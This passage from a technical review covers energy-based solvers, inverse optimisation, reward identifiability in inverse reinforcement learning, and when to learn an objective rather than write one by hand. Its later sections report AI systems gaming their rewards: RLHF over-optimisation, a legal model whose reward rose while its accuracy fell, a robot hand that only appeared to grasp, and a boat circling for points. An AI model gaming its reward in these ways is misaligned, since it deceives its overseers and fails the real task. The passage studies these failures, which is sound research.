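IREM provided early evidence that longer searches can help. Du and colleagues trained it with five steps on graphs of up to ten nodes, but its error kept falling with more steps, even on graphs of 30 nodes. A recurrent network did not improve in this way. The extra steps helped most on harder problems. At test time, they adjusted the step size by hand, using smaller steps for harder problems, so that the energy fell smoothly.

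EBR was trained with at most 78 descent steps per puzzle and tested with up to 1,344 (64 rounds of 21 steps). The table shows its accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme.

| Model | 8 rounds | 16 rounds | 32 rounds | 64 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBR, one search | 92.0% | 96.8% | 98.7% | 99.4% |
| EBR, best of five by energy | 99.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| GRAM, one search | 80.2% | 86.6% | 90.7% | – |
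| TRM | 79.3% | 83.6% | 86.6% | – |

For a single search, doubling the number of rounds removes about 60% of the remaining errors at first, and just over half in the last doubling. The accuracy gained per doubling shrinks from 4.8 points to 0.7. The results stop at 64 rounds. With five searches, accuracy on this test is already close to perfect at 32 rounds, and going to 64 adds only 0.06 points, which is within the spread between training runs.

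Models without an energy also improve with longer runs. TRM's accuracy rises to 90.4% after 128 rounds and 92.1% after 320. The EBR reaches about the same accuracy in eight rounds, each taking half as much computation, and its final accuracy is higher.

The EBR can also stop early on easy puzzles. If each search stops once the slope of the energy is below a threshold, the average number of rounds falls from 64 to 5.6 with no loss of accuracy. Using a fixed eight rounds takes more computation but solves only 92.0% of the puzzles. These results are good evidence that a solver can use more computation where a problem needs it. But if the threshold is too high, searches stop after about two rounds on average and accuracy falls to 74%.

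Early stopping also explains much of the claim that the EBR needs up to 345 times less computation than EqR. This figure compares eight EBR searches with 128 EqR searches, both at about 99.8 to 99.9% accuracy. Running fewer searches accounts for a factor of 16, using less computation per round for a factor of 2, and early stopping for a factor of about 11. EqR ran its full 64 rounds every time, so only the EBR benefited from early stopping. Without early stopping, the EBR would still use about 32 times less computation.

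Extra computation can go into more searches instead of longer ones. Eight searches of eight rounds take as much computation as one search of 64 rounds and have similar accuracy (99.6% versus 99.4%). Separate searches can run in parallel, so they may give an answer sooner.

The evidence for language is weaker. Gladstone and colleagues report that extra computation improved the EBT's results by up to 29%. The ordinary transformer did not improve at all, but it could not have, because the test was designed so that it made exactly one pass per token. They did not compare the EBT with a larger transformer that uses the same total computation. The EBT was also their smallest model, with 6 million weights outside the embeddings.

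In the bracket-matching test of the training recipe, longer searches account for less than half of the 18.7% gain reported earlier, and choosing the candidate with the lowest energy accounts for the rest. Without the replay buffer, which is meant to help longer searches, the gain from more steps alone was 14.8%, about twice as large as with the buffer. But these percentages compare each model with its own starting point, so a model that starts out worse has more room to improve.

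Early in training, choosing among ten candidates by energy sometimes gave worse predictions than choosing between two, probably because a larger set was more likely to include a bad candidate with a low energy. Gladstone and colleagues found this happened less after more training. On the bracket-matching task, the gain from choosing among five candidates rose from 4–8% to 10–14% as training continued, but they did not see this trend on other test sets.

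A longer search can also make answers worse. In *Reasoning as Energy Minimization over Structured Latent Trajectories*, Johansson (2026) turned each problem into a hidden vector, used descent to lower the energy of a chain of eight such vectors, and decoded the last one into an answer. On logic problems with five variables, decoding the first vector directly scored about 95%, but decoding after the descent scored about 56%. On shortest paths, every method scored between 0 and 3%. On arithmetic, the energy was nearly flat and had almost no correlation with the error (r = 0.073).

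The logic score is hard to interpret. Johansson defines it as the share of satisfied rules, but random guessing satisfies seven out of eight rules on average when each rule has three variables. A score of 56% would then be far below chance, unless it measures the share of problems solved completely. The paper's plots are also inconsistent about whether the score falls during the descent or stays flat.

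The failure most likely comes from the training. Johansson trained the decoder only on hidden vectors from before the search, and trained the energy contrastively, without any signal from the decoded answers. The search lowered the energy but led to hidden vectors that the decoder had not been trained on. A bilevel outer loss would have penalised this, because it measures the answer at the end of the search. Johansson proposes training the decoder on search results as well and keeping the search close to its start, but reports no results for either.

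## Do desired solutions determine a single objective?

Desired solutions do not determine a single objective. A desired solution fixes where the minimum of E lies, but infinitely many functions have their minimum at the same place. Applying any strictly increasing function to E, such as multiplying it by ten, keeps all candidates in the same order, so the lowest one stays lowest. Adding a term that depends only on the problem a doesn't move the minimum either. The energies of all other candidates can also take any values above the minimum.

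The objectives (x − 2)² and 100(x − 2)² both have their minimum at 2, so exact desired solutions fit both equally well. If a user then adds the term x² to each, the first has its minimum at 1 and the second at about 1.98. In general, κ(x − 2)² + x² has its minimum at 2κ/(κ + 1), which can be anywhere between 0 and 2 depending on κ, and the original data do not determine κ.

Training with a short search favours one scale of E, but only because the scale acts like a step size. With a step size of 0.001, ten steps from 0 reach 1.79 on the steeper function and only 0.04 on the gentler one, so the outer loss is lower for the steeper one. With a step size of 0.1, the gentler function reaches 1.79 and the search diverges on the steeper one. Neither result shows how much it matters that x is close to 2.

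Adding a constraint can also lead to different solutions for objectives that previously had the same one. In the next table, x has two entries, and all three objectives have their minimum at (2, 2).

| Objective | With the constraint x_1 + x_2 ≤ 2 | With the added cost x_1² + x_2² |
|---|---|---|
| E_1 = (x_1 − 2)² + (x_2 − 2)² | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| E_2 = 100 · E_1 | (1, 1) | (1.98, 1.98) |
| E_3 = 100(x_1 − 2)² + (x_2 − 2)² | (1.98, 0.02) | (1.98, 1) |

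E_1 and E_2 rank all candidates in the same order, so they select the same solutions under any constraint. They can select different solutions when another cost is added to each, because the result then depends on how much the candidates' values differ as well as on their order.

The scale of each term does not matter if some candidate satisfies all the requirements. Dai and Du describe idealised energies that are 0 for every acceptable candidate and a large constant for the rest. The sum of two such energies is 0 for exactly the candidates that are acceptable under both, whatever the constants are. More generally, a candidate that minimises two terms separately also minimises their weighted sum for any positive weights. The ambiguity in scale matters when requirements conflict, as x² and (x − 2)² do.

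### Inverse optimisation

Operations researchers have studied this problem for decades under the name inverse optimisation. Ahuja and Orlin (2001), in *Inverse Optimization*, considered linear programmes, which minimise a weighted sum of the entries of x under linear constraints. For a given solution, they described all the weights that make it optimal and chose those closest to a prior estimate. They showed that finding these weights is also a linear programme, whether distance from the estimate is measured by the sum of the absolute changes or by the largest one.

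One application is in seismology. Geologists assume that earthquake waves travel along the quickest path, but have only rough estimates of how long each path takes. Suppose the estimates are 30 seconds for path 1 and 20 seconds for path 2, but the wave takes path 1. Any pair of times in which path 1 is no slower is consistent with this, including 5 and 6 seconds or 20 and 90. Minimising the largest change to the estimates gives 25 seconds for both. Minimising the sum of the changes doesn't give a unique answer, since 20 and 20, 30 and 30, and every equal pair in between require a total change of 10. All of these closest estimates make the two paths equally fast, so a solver that uses them could still return path 2.

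The ambiguity is sometimes useful. Ahuja and Orlin give the example of a traffic planner who sets tolls so that drivers choose the routes that are best for the whole network. Any tolls with this effect will do, so the planner can pick the lowest. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in a review also titled *Inverse Optimization*, call this a design problem and distinguish it from estimation, where the objective should describe how somebody actually decides.

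### Comparing decisions or comparing costs

Real decisions are noisy, and often no choice of weights makes all of them optimal. An estimation method then needs a loss, and Chan and colleagues compare several. The distance loss measures how far the observed decision is from the predicted one, as the outer loss of the bilevel problem does. The suboptimality loss measures how much worse the observed decision scores than the best available one. For decisions that satisfy the constraints, this loss is the energy gap discussed under training without the solver.

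Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, proved that the choice can matter even with unlimited data. Their example is the objective x² − (θ + u)x with x between 0 and 10, where u is a known input and the true θ is 10. When u = 0, the best decision is 5. When u = 20, the upper limit reduces the best decision from 15 to 10. The recorded decisions are off by 1 in either direction, which gives 4, 6, 9 and 11 equally often.

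Minimising the squared distance recovers θ = 10. The records of 9 and 11 do not affect this estimate, because the predicted decision at u = 20 is 10 for every θ from 0 to 10. Two earlier methods, which measure how badly each record violates the optimality conditions, give estimates that approach 9.84 and 6.59 as the data grow. Minimising the absolute difference in objective value gives 8. That loss penalises a record of 9 or 11, and the penalty grows with θ, so the estimate is too low. Without the upper limit, this particular bias would disappear. Aswani and colleagues note that the two kinds of loss differ most in problems with constraints.

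The distance loss is harder to minimise than the suboptimality loss. For linear programmes, minimising the suboptimality loss is itself a linear programme. The distance loss can jump, as in the earlier example of minimising θx between −1 and 1. Aswani and colleagues also proved that minimising it is NP-hard even when the inner problem is convex, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. One of their two algorithms searches a grid of weights and is practical only for up to four or five weights. We can therefore conclude little from their guarantees about gradient training of a deep energy, which may stop at a poor local minimum of the outer loss.

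They also tested the distance loss on real decisions, the temperatures that occupants chose for one thermostat in a university building. The model was

θ_1(x − 76)² + (x − θ_2 − u)², with x between 70 and 76,

where x is the chosen temperature and u the outdoor temperature, both in degrees Fahrenheit. The first term stands for saving energy and the second for comfort. With 1,000 training points, the distance loss gave a mean squared error of 1.31 on 14,500 other records, compared with 2.22 and 2.21 for the two earlier methods. That is a typical error of about 1.1 degrees instead of 1.5. It is good evidence for better predictions, but nobody knows the occupants' true trade-off, so it can't show that the estimated θ_1 is right.

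The advantage of the distance loss can take a lot of data to appear. In a simulation where the fitted model could not match the process that generated the data, one of the earlier methods predicted better than the distance loss with 10 to 50 data points, but the distance loss was clearly better with 300 or more.

The right loss also depends on where the noise comes from. *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization* (2025) contrasts noise in the recorded decision with noise in the objective. Noise in the objective arises when, for example, a driver misjudges the traffic and picks the best route for slightly wrong travel times. That route may share no road with the predicted one and still take only a minute longer, so a loss based on the distance between the two routes would exaggerate the error.

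### Rewards behind behaviour

The same ambiguity arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's rewards from the decisions it makes over time. The agent moves through a series of states, chooses an action in each, and collects rewards. Its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, is optimal if it earns the highest expected total reward, with later rewards weighted less by a discount factor ρ below 1.

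In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Zero reward everywhere, the counterpart of a collapsed energy, is always among them because it makes every policy optimal. As Chan and colleagues explain, Ng and Russell looked for a reward under which the observed actions beat the next best ones by a wide margin, and penalised large rewards.

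Ruling out zero still leaves infinitely many rewards. Give every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), called its potential, and add

ρΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′. Over two moves, from s_0 to s_1 to s_2, the additions come to

[ρΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + ρ[ρΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] = ρ²Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_0).

When the terms for two consecutive moves are added, the potential of the middle state cancels. Over an infinite sequence of moves with bounded potentials, only −Φ(s_0) remains. Actions don't affect this term, so this change to the reward, called potential-based shaping, leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

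This ambiguity can still cause errors if the environment changes. Suppose an agent turns left at a junction to reach place G, where it collects a reward of 1 before the trip ends. Setting the potential Φ(G) = 1 and all other potentials to 0 moves the reward one step earlier, so the agent gets ρ, the discount factor, for moving to G and nothing once it is there. Both rewards lead to the same behaviour, so a learner can't tell them apart by observing the agent. If the learner stores the new one as a reward for turning left, and roadworks later swap where the two roads lead, an agent using that reward will still turn left and miss G.

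Jeon and colleagues liken their method to inverse reinforcement learning, but the two leave different things ambiguous. If x is a whole trajectory and a is its starting state, reward shaping only adds a term to the objective that depends on a. The learned objective assigns one number to the whole trajectory, so reward cannot be moved between steps. However, a trajectory shows the agent's choice in every state it visits, whereas a training pair (a,t) shows only one answer to one problem.

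### Maximum entropy and identifiability

Maximum entropy is a common way to choose among the remaining rewards. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Dai and Du show that the highest-entropy distribution with given feature averages gives each candidate a probability proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features. In inverse reinforcement learning, that weighted sum is the total reward of a trajectory.

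Imperfect behaviour then becomes informative about the rewards. If a driver takes one route on 90% of days and another on the rest, exact optimality would require the two routes to be equally good. Under maximum entropy, their rewards differ by ln 9, or about 2.2. Zero reward no longer fits, since it would make both routes equally likely. But the difference of 2.2 depends on the assumed temperature, which sets how random the choices are. Doubling both the rewards and the temperature gives the same 90%.

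Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, repeat that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward, and offer a resolution for problems with entropy regularisation. In these problems the agent gains something from keeping its choices random, so it takes every action with some probability. If π(b|s) is the probability of action b in state s, the rewards that fit are

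r(s,b) = ln π(b|s) + V(s) − ρ · (average of V(s′) over the next states s′),

where V can be any function of the state. The part that depends on V is shaping with Φ = −V. With ten states and four actions there are 40 rewards to find. The policy supplies 30 independent probabilities, which leaves ten numbers open, one for each state.

Observing the same agent in a second environment, where the actions have different effects, can determine these numbers. The 40 rewards must be the same in both environments, which gives 40 equations for 20 unknown values of V. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the rewards up to a constant added to all of them, which does not affect behaviour in an endless task. The calculation assumes that the observer knows the exact policy in both environments, the effects of every action, the discount factor and the degree of randomness. A finite set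 of demonstrations gives only estimates of the policy, which are poor for actions that the agent rarely takes.

### What narrows the set

Varied problems help with single solutions too. In the thermostat model, away from the limits, the best temperature is

x = (76θ_1 + θ_2 + u) / (1 + θ_1).

If it is 80 degrees outside and the occupant sets the thermostat to 74, the weights θ_1 = 1 and θ_2 = −8 fit that choice, and so do θ_1 = 3 and θ_2 = −12. When it is 76 degrees outside, the first pair predicts a setting of 72 and the second predicts 73, so we can tell the two pairs apart by also observing the occupant's choice at that temperature.

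Constraints can make weights easier or harder to identify from solutions. In the table at the start of this section, the constraint x_1 + x_2 ≤ 2 separated E_1 from E_3 because it forced a trade-off between the entries. Aswani and colleagues give an example in which a constraint makes identification harder. The objective is (x − θ)², with θ between 0 and 2. Without a constraint, the solution equals θ. With the constraint x ≤ 1, a solution of 1 is compatible with every θ from 1 to 2. Varying the problem can make θ identifiable again. If the objective is (x − θ − u)² and u is sometimes −1, the solution in those cases is θ − 1, which determines θ.

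These examples work because a formula links the problems. The thermostat model uses the same θ_1 and θ_2 every day, and it fixes the weight of the comfort term at 1, which settles the scale. A sufficiently flexible network has no such link. It can represent

E_θ(x,a) = s(a) · ‖x − f(a)‖²,

where f(a) is the desired solution and s(a) is any positive function of the problem. Even the desired solutions to every possible problem would leave s(a) open. For a deep energy, then, more training pairs improve the predictions but do not by themselves determine the shape of the objective. Building in a known structure can do so, as with the Horn-Schunck energy when only λ is unknown.

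Information about other candidates also narrows the set of possible objectives. An expert's judgement that (2.5, 2) is better than (2, 3) rules out E_3, which gives them energies of 25 and 1, but is consistent with E_1, which gives them 0.25 and 1. Near-optimal alternatives help too, because they show the directions in which the objective rises slowly. But no ranking can distinguish E_1 from E_2, because both order the candidates the same way. Distinguishing them requires a decision that trades off the unknown objective against a known one. For example, if someone minimises κ(x − 2)² + x² and chooses x = 1.5, then κ must be 3.

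Regularisation adds no information about the true objective unless the preference behind it is correct. Choosing the closest cost vector, the smallest reward or the distribution with the highest entropy is a way to select one of the objectives that fit the desired solutions. Fixing the overall scale, for example by requiring the weights to sum to 1, is harmless unless someone adds another cost, but preferring small weights can remove a term that the training problems did not test.

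### Predicting solutions or recovering the objective

Aswani and colleagues distinguish risk consistency from estimation consistency. An estimator is risk consistent if, as the data grow, its predictions approach the best that the chosen model allows. It is estimation consistent if its weights approach the true ones. Unlike risk consistency, estimation consistency requires that the model is correct and that different weights lead to different solutions.

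Ambiguity in the objective does little harm to prediction. If two objectives have the same minimiser on every problem, it doesn't matter which one the solver uses, provided it finds the minimum. Objectives that have the same minimisers on the training problems may have different ones on new problems, but a network that predicts solutions directly has the same difficulty.

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, which for a driver might include speed and distance from other cars. A policy that collects nearly the same average total of each feature as the expert also earns nearly the same reward, for any weights that are not too large. Their algorithm may not recover the expert's reward, but its policy performs almost as well as the expert under that reward.

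The ambiguity is a problem when the aim is to recover the true objective. An economist who wants to know how much comfort an occupant would give up to save energy needs the true θ_1, not just a good prediction of tomorrow's temperature setting. Someone who adds a term to a learned objective needs its scale to be right, and someone who adds a constraint needs it to rank correctly the solutions that used to be second best. People want an objective instead of a direct network for these uses, so the ambiguity weakens part of the case for learning one.

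An alternative is to keep all the objectives that fit the desired solutions. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) combine prior knowledge with the expert's actions to obtain a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single one. In the example with the added cost x², if κ = 1 and κ = 100 were equally probable, the solution would be 1 or 1.98 with equal probability, and the user would know that the data had not determined which.

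## When are examples a better way to specify an objective than writing it by hand?

Examples are better when people can supply right answers but can't write down what makes them right, and when they will use the trained objective on similar problems with the same solver. In optical flow, for example, animation software can record the true motion of every pixel, but nobody has a good formula for recognising a wall after a shadow has passed over it. A written formula is better when the goal is easy to state, as in Sudoku, or when someone has to check in advance how the system will treat unfamiliar cases.

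### Four ways to specify an objective

People can also supply demonstrations or preferences between pairs of outputs. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from the demonstrations. A reward is an energy with the opposite sign, so higher is better.

Preferences are common in training language models, where the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A network called a reward model then learns to give each answer a score R such that

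P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(R_2 − R_1)).

Scoring 1 point higher than another answer corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, and scoring 3 points higher corresponds to a 95% chance. Reinforcement learning then changes the language model so that its answers score higher.

| Method | What people supply | What training produces | What the optimiser uses afterwards | How errors show |
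|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written formula | Terms and their weights | Nothing, or only the weights | The formula | A solution scores well but isn't what people wanted, often because of a term they can identify |
| Desired solutions with bilevel training | Problems with answers, and an outer loss | An energy for candidate solutions | The energy, with the solver from training | Test answers lie far from the known ones; errors on other kinds of problem can go unnoticed |
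| Demonstrations | Behaviour in one or more environments | A reward for states and actions | The reward, often in a new environment | The agent does well in familiar situations and fails in new ones |
| Preferences | Choices between two outputs | A reward model | The reward model's score | The score keeps rising while people's opinion of the outputs falls |

A desired solution carries far more information than a preference. A true flow field gives two numbers for every pixel, while a choice between two flow fields gives a single bit. But choosing is easier than producing a solution, since many people can tell which of two summaries is better without being able to write a good one.

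### What people still choose by hand

Bilevel training still requires someone to choose the outer loss, the examples, the network's structure and the solver. In their optical flow test, Jeon and colleagues made all four choices by hand and kept the Horn-Schunck formula around the learned features. They recommend a structure that resembles an existing hand-made objective but is more general, because data and computing power are limited.

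They also expect a learned objective to be less sensitive to hand-tuned settings, but later experience does not fully support this. Gladstone and colleagues found that a badly chosen step size or number of steps often made training unstable. Chen and colleagues chose the number of steps at random, between 15 and 21 for most training rounds but between 7 and 15 for the first. They also gave later steps more weight in the loss and had to limit gradient size on mazes.

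The outer loss still has to be written by hand, but this is easier than writing the objective because the loss can refer to the desired solution t. It only has to measure how far an answer is from t, not describe what makes t correct. It can even be the metric used to evaluate the system, but someone still has to choose that metric. For example, average end-point error counts a two-pixel mistake in the sky as much as one at the edge of a pedestrian.

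When several answers are equally good, distance from t can be a very poor measure of an answer's quality. Suppose the task is to colour ten nodes in a row with two colours, 0 and 1, so that neighbours differ. There are two valid answers, one starting with 0 and the other with 1. If t is the first, the second differs from it at all ten nodes and has a squared error of 10. An answer that copies t except for one node in the middle has a squared error of only 1, although that node has the same colour as both its neighbours.

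If both answers are equally common in the training data, predicting their average minimises the squared error, as with the two square roots of 9. Here the average is 0.5 for every node, which isn't a colouring.

Counting the neighbours that share a colour would be a much better outer loss, and it takes one line to write. But this count is already a complete objective, so desired solutions are no longer needed to define what is right, and a learned energy could only make the search easier. When nobody can write such a rule, training needs several valid answers for each problem and a way to match searches to them, as Chen and colleagues did for N-Queens.

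### Over-optimisation

A learned objective is only approximately right, so candidates can score well either because they are good or because the network scores them too highly. A stronger search finds more of both kinds. Over-optimisation occurs when further search improves the score but makes the true result worse.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes two ways in which the score can differ from the true quality. In the first, the score equals the quality plus independent random noise. If the quality and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, an answer that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better, but more search still helps. In the second, the errors grow as the search leaves the region covered by the training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, a reward model may keep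 rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues think this second effect causes most of the decline they measured.

Human judgements would have been too expensive for their experiment, so they used a substitute:

1. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights took the place of people, and its score counted as the true quality.
2. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, learned from these comparisons.
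3. The team optimised answers against a small model, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.
4. The gold model scored the results.

The gold score first rose and then fell. To measure how far optimisation had gone, the team used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how much the distribution of answers has changed from the original one. With d as its square root, the gain in gold score followed

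best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, best-of-n sampling gains most at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt, and the whole gain is gone at d = 5. The team had chosen the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is strong evidence that the curve is regular, at least in this set-up.

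Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models hardly beat chance. A larger language model reached its peak gold score at almost the same divergence as a smaller one.

Overoptimisation also happens without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits the rise and fall in performance of methods that train a language model directly on preferences well.

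The newest measurements of the effect of the amount of data come from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion weights and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest achievable gold score grew roughly with √(ln M), where M is now the number of comparisons. Their explanation is that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the best of n draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

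For the smallest reward model, ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, fitted almost as well as √(ln M), so the slow growth is more certain than the exact law. The theory also implies that the KL divergence permitted during optimisation should grow with ln M, so a million comparisons would justify roughly twice the divergence that a thousand do. The tests only covered selecting or reweighting answers that a model had already generated, so they don't show whether this rule holds for reinforcement learning.

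The decline can start early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked a legal reasoning model as it was trained. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the model's reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end, its accuracy on a larger test had dropped by 43 percentage points, and its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

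Objectives built from very few examples have the same weakness. *BayesPO* (2026) searches for good language model instructions by lowering an energy computed from six examples. On one task, the energy kept falling while test accuracy dropped from 81% to 49%, probably because the chosen instruction included a rule about length that happened to fit those six examples. On two other tasks, accuracy rose substantially when the energy fell.

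Optimising an imperfect objective doesn't always make the results worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is always too high by the same amount, which still ranks all answers correctly, so no amount of selection by it can do systematic harm. Errors matter only if the search can reach and exploit them.

### Does bilevel training prevent it?

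Bilevel training has an advantage here because the search runs before every weight update. If x_N ends up in a false minimum, the outer loss is large and the update adjusts the weights to weaken that minimum. A reward model usually learns from outputs that the language model produced before the optimisation began, so nothing corrects the errors that the optimiser finds later.

Gladstone and colleagues similarly argue that a network that generates answers can exploit the errors of a separate network that checks them. They report that combining the two in one energy function solves this, but their mixed results when using energy to choose among several candidates leave some doubt.

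The closest direct test comes from reward models. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) optimised a language model against a reward model, collected new comparisons of its outputs, retrained the reward model and repeated this for four rounds. A larger reward model again stood in for people and provided the gold score. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, with the language model restarted from its original weights each time, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergence. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best.

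Correcting the reward model on the outputs the optimiser produces therefore helps a lot. But most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Restarting the language model each round also helped. When each round continued from the previous round's model, damage from earlier over-optimisation persisted, and the gold score never rose above zero in the last two rounds.

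Gao and colleagues had predicted the benefit of such rounds from their formula. If α and β stay constant and the total distance d is split into k equal rounds, the final gold score rises by βd ln k, so each doubling of k adds the same amount. Bilevel training can be seen as an extreme version, with a new round at every update and a known right answer in place of a comparison. We can't use the formula to estimate how much this helps, because Gao and colleagues expect it to break down when the rounds become very short.

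The protection covers only the searches that training runs. Suppose an energy has a false minimum, lower than the right one, that a search reaches from one random start in 1,000. If training runs one search per problem, the false minimum affects 0.1% of the searches and hardly changes the average loss. But if a user later runs many searches on a problem and keeps the result with the lowest energy, that result will be wrong if even one search reaches the false minimum. The chance of this is 0.5% with five searches and 63% with 1,000.

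A different solver can also reach points where training never corrected the objective. The regression test by Amos and Yarats showed that an energy trained with gradient descent as the solver may have no minimum at the right answers. Running the solver for more steps carries the same risk unless training rewards stopping at the right answer. On new kinds of problem, the search may pass through regions where training never used the outer loss to check the result.

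An energy function trained without any signal from the final answers lacks the protection. In Johansson's logic test, the searches for eight different formulas all ended in the same small region, and most of what distinguished the problems at the start had disappeared.

### When nobody knows the right answer

In some tasks there is no t to aim for. A laboratory may have measured thousands of proteins and want one that is better than all of them. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, learn a score f for such designs, where higher is better. Ordinary training would fit f to the measured values, but gradient ascent then easily finds useless designs with high scores. Their loss adds a correction:

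½(f(x) − y)² + α[f(x_T) − f(x)]

Here x is a known design, y is its measured value, and x_T is the design reached after T steps of gradient ascent from x. The second part lowers the score at x_T and raises it at x. The method gave the best results on four of seven tasks, which included proteins, robot bodies and superconductors.

This resembles bilevel training because the loss includes designs that the optimiser itself finds. But nobody knows the true value of x_T, so training lowers its score even if it is an excellent design. A large α therefore keeps the search close to the known designs. Trabucco and colleagues also run the search for 50 steps both during and after training, so that it stays where they have corrected the score.

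Desired solutions are sometimes easy to generate. For example, adding noise to a clean photograph produces a noisy input whose desired solution is the original photograph. In other tasks, people can't produce a good solution but can recognise one, so learning the objective from their preferences works better. If they can do neither, for instance because a plan's effects will take decades to appear, both methods lack reliable data.

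People can also misjudge the solutions they are shown. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Their experiment excludes this kind of error because the gold model is right by definition. Bilevel training does not protect against it. If the desired solutions contain a systematic mistake, the test answers probably do too, so the outer loss will be low despite the mistake.

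The quality of the desired solutions also limits how good the learned objective can be. If a driver's route takes 30 minutes and the search finds one that takes 25, the outer loss treats the difference as an error, whereas a written objective such as travel time would score the faster route higher.

### A written objective as evidence

Written objectives can also be misleading in new situations. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so its value in the reward is arbitrary, and the robot may drive through it.

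Their method treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one. A reward is a weighted sum of features φ, such as the number of cells of each terrain on a route. If the engineer intends the weights w, the probability that she writes the weights w̃ is proportional to

exp(β · average of wᵀφ over the routes that w̃ leads to in the training environment),

where β expresses how good she is at writing rewards. The robot then proceeds in three steps:

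1. It works out how it would behave in the training environment under the written reward.
2. It gives a high probability to those weights under which this behaviour is good compared with the alternatives.
3. In a new environment, it draws a sample of these weights and chooses the route whose worst score over the sample is highest.

The training environment has no lava, so the weight for lava doesn't affect how good the robot's behaviour is there, and the second step can't determine that weight. Suppose reaching the target adds 10 and each dirt cell subtracts 1. The direct route crosses three dirt cells and one lava cell, and a detour crosses six dirt cells. If the written reward happens to give lava a weight of 0, the direct route scores 7 and the detour 4. But if −10, 0 and 10 are all plausible weights for lava, the direct route could score as low as −3 while the detour still scores 4, so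 the robot takes the detour.

In simulations with lava on 5% of the test map, the method reliably kept the robot off the lava as long as its sensors identified each terrain. In a harder version, the robot received only 50 raw measurements per cell. The method still worked well if the written reward used those measurements directly, but did worse if the reward depended on a classifier trained on the familiar terrains, which could mistake lava for the target.

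The worst-case rule also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good. If the unknown cell held gold worth 10, the direct route would have scored 17. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask the engineer instead. The method also assumes that the intended reward is a weighted sum of the available features, and it requires solving planning problems to interpret the written reward.

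*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) builds on the same idea by having the engineer write a separate reward for each environment, instead of one formula that works in all of them. The method then combines these rewards as evidence about a single intended reward. This made the engineer's task easier and gave better results overall.

The worst-case rule can also be used with learned rewards. In one variant, Wolf and colleagues optimised the lowest score from any reward model trained so far. With larger reward models, this variant came close to their best method by the fourth round.

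### The case for writing it down

The strongest argument for a written objective is that people can find out why it failed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a racing boat in a game that circled to collect points instead of finishing the race, and a vacuum cleaner that threw out its dust to collect it again. Anyone who reads the two rewards can see the mistake, because one counted points and the other counted dust collected. When a learned energy function assigns lower energy to a wrong answer than to the right one, reading the function doesn't show why.

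A formula is also easier to change. The square in the Horn-Schunck smoothness term tends to blur outlines. If an engineer replaces it with the absolute value, a jump of 10 pixels adds 10λ to the energy whether it happens at once or over ten steps, so blurring no longer lowers the energy. She can work this out before running the program. A neural network usually has no single weight she could change to do this, so she would have to add examples with sharp outlines, train again, and test whether anything else had changed.

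Finally, a written rule applies even to problems that resemble none of the examples. If a robot must never exceed a certain speed, a hard limit in the solver enforces this on every problem. Learning from even a thousand examples of slow driving doesn't guarantee that the robot will stay under the limit in unfamiliar situations.

People can write part of an objective by hand and learn the rest from examples. In computed tomography, they can write the data-fit term and learn only the regulariser. They can also add a hand-written restriction to a learned energy, as Chen and colleagues did for mazes.
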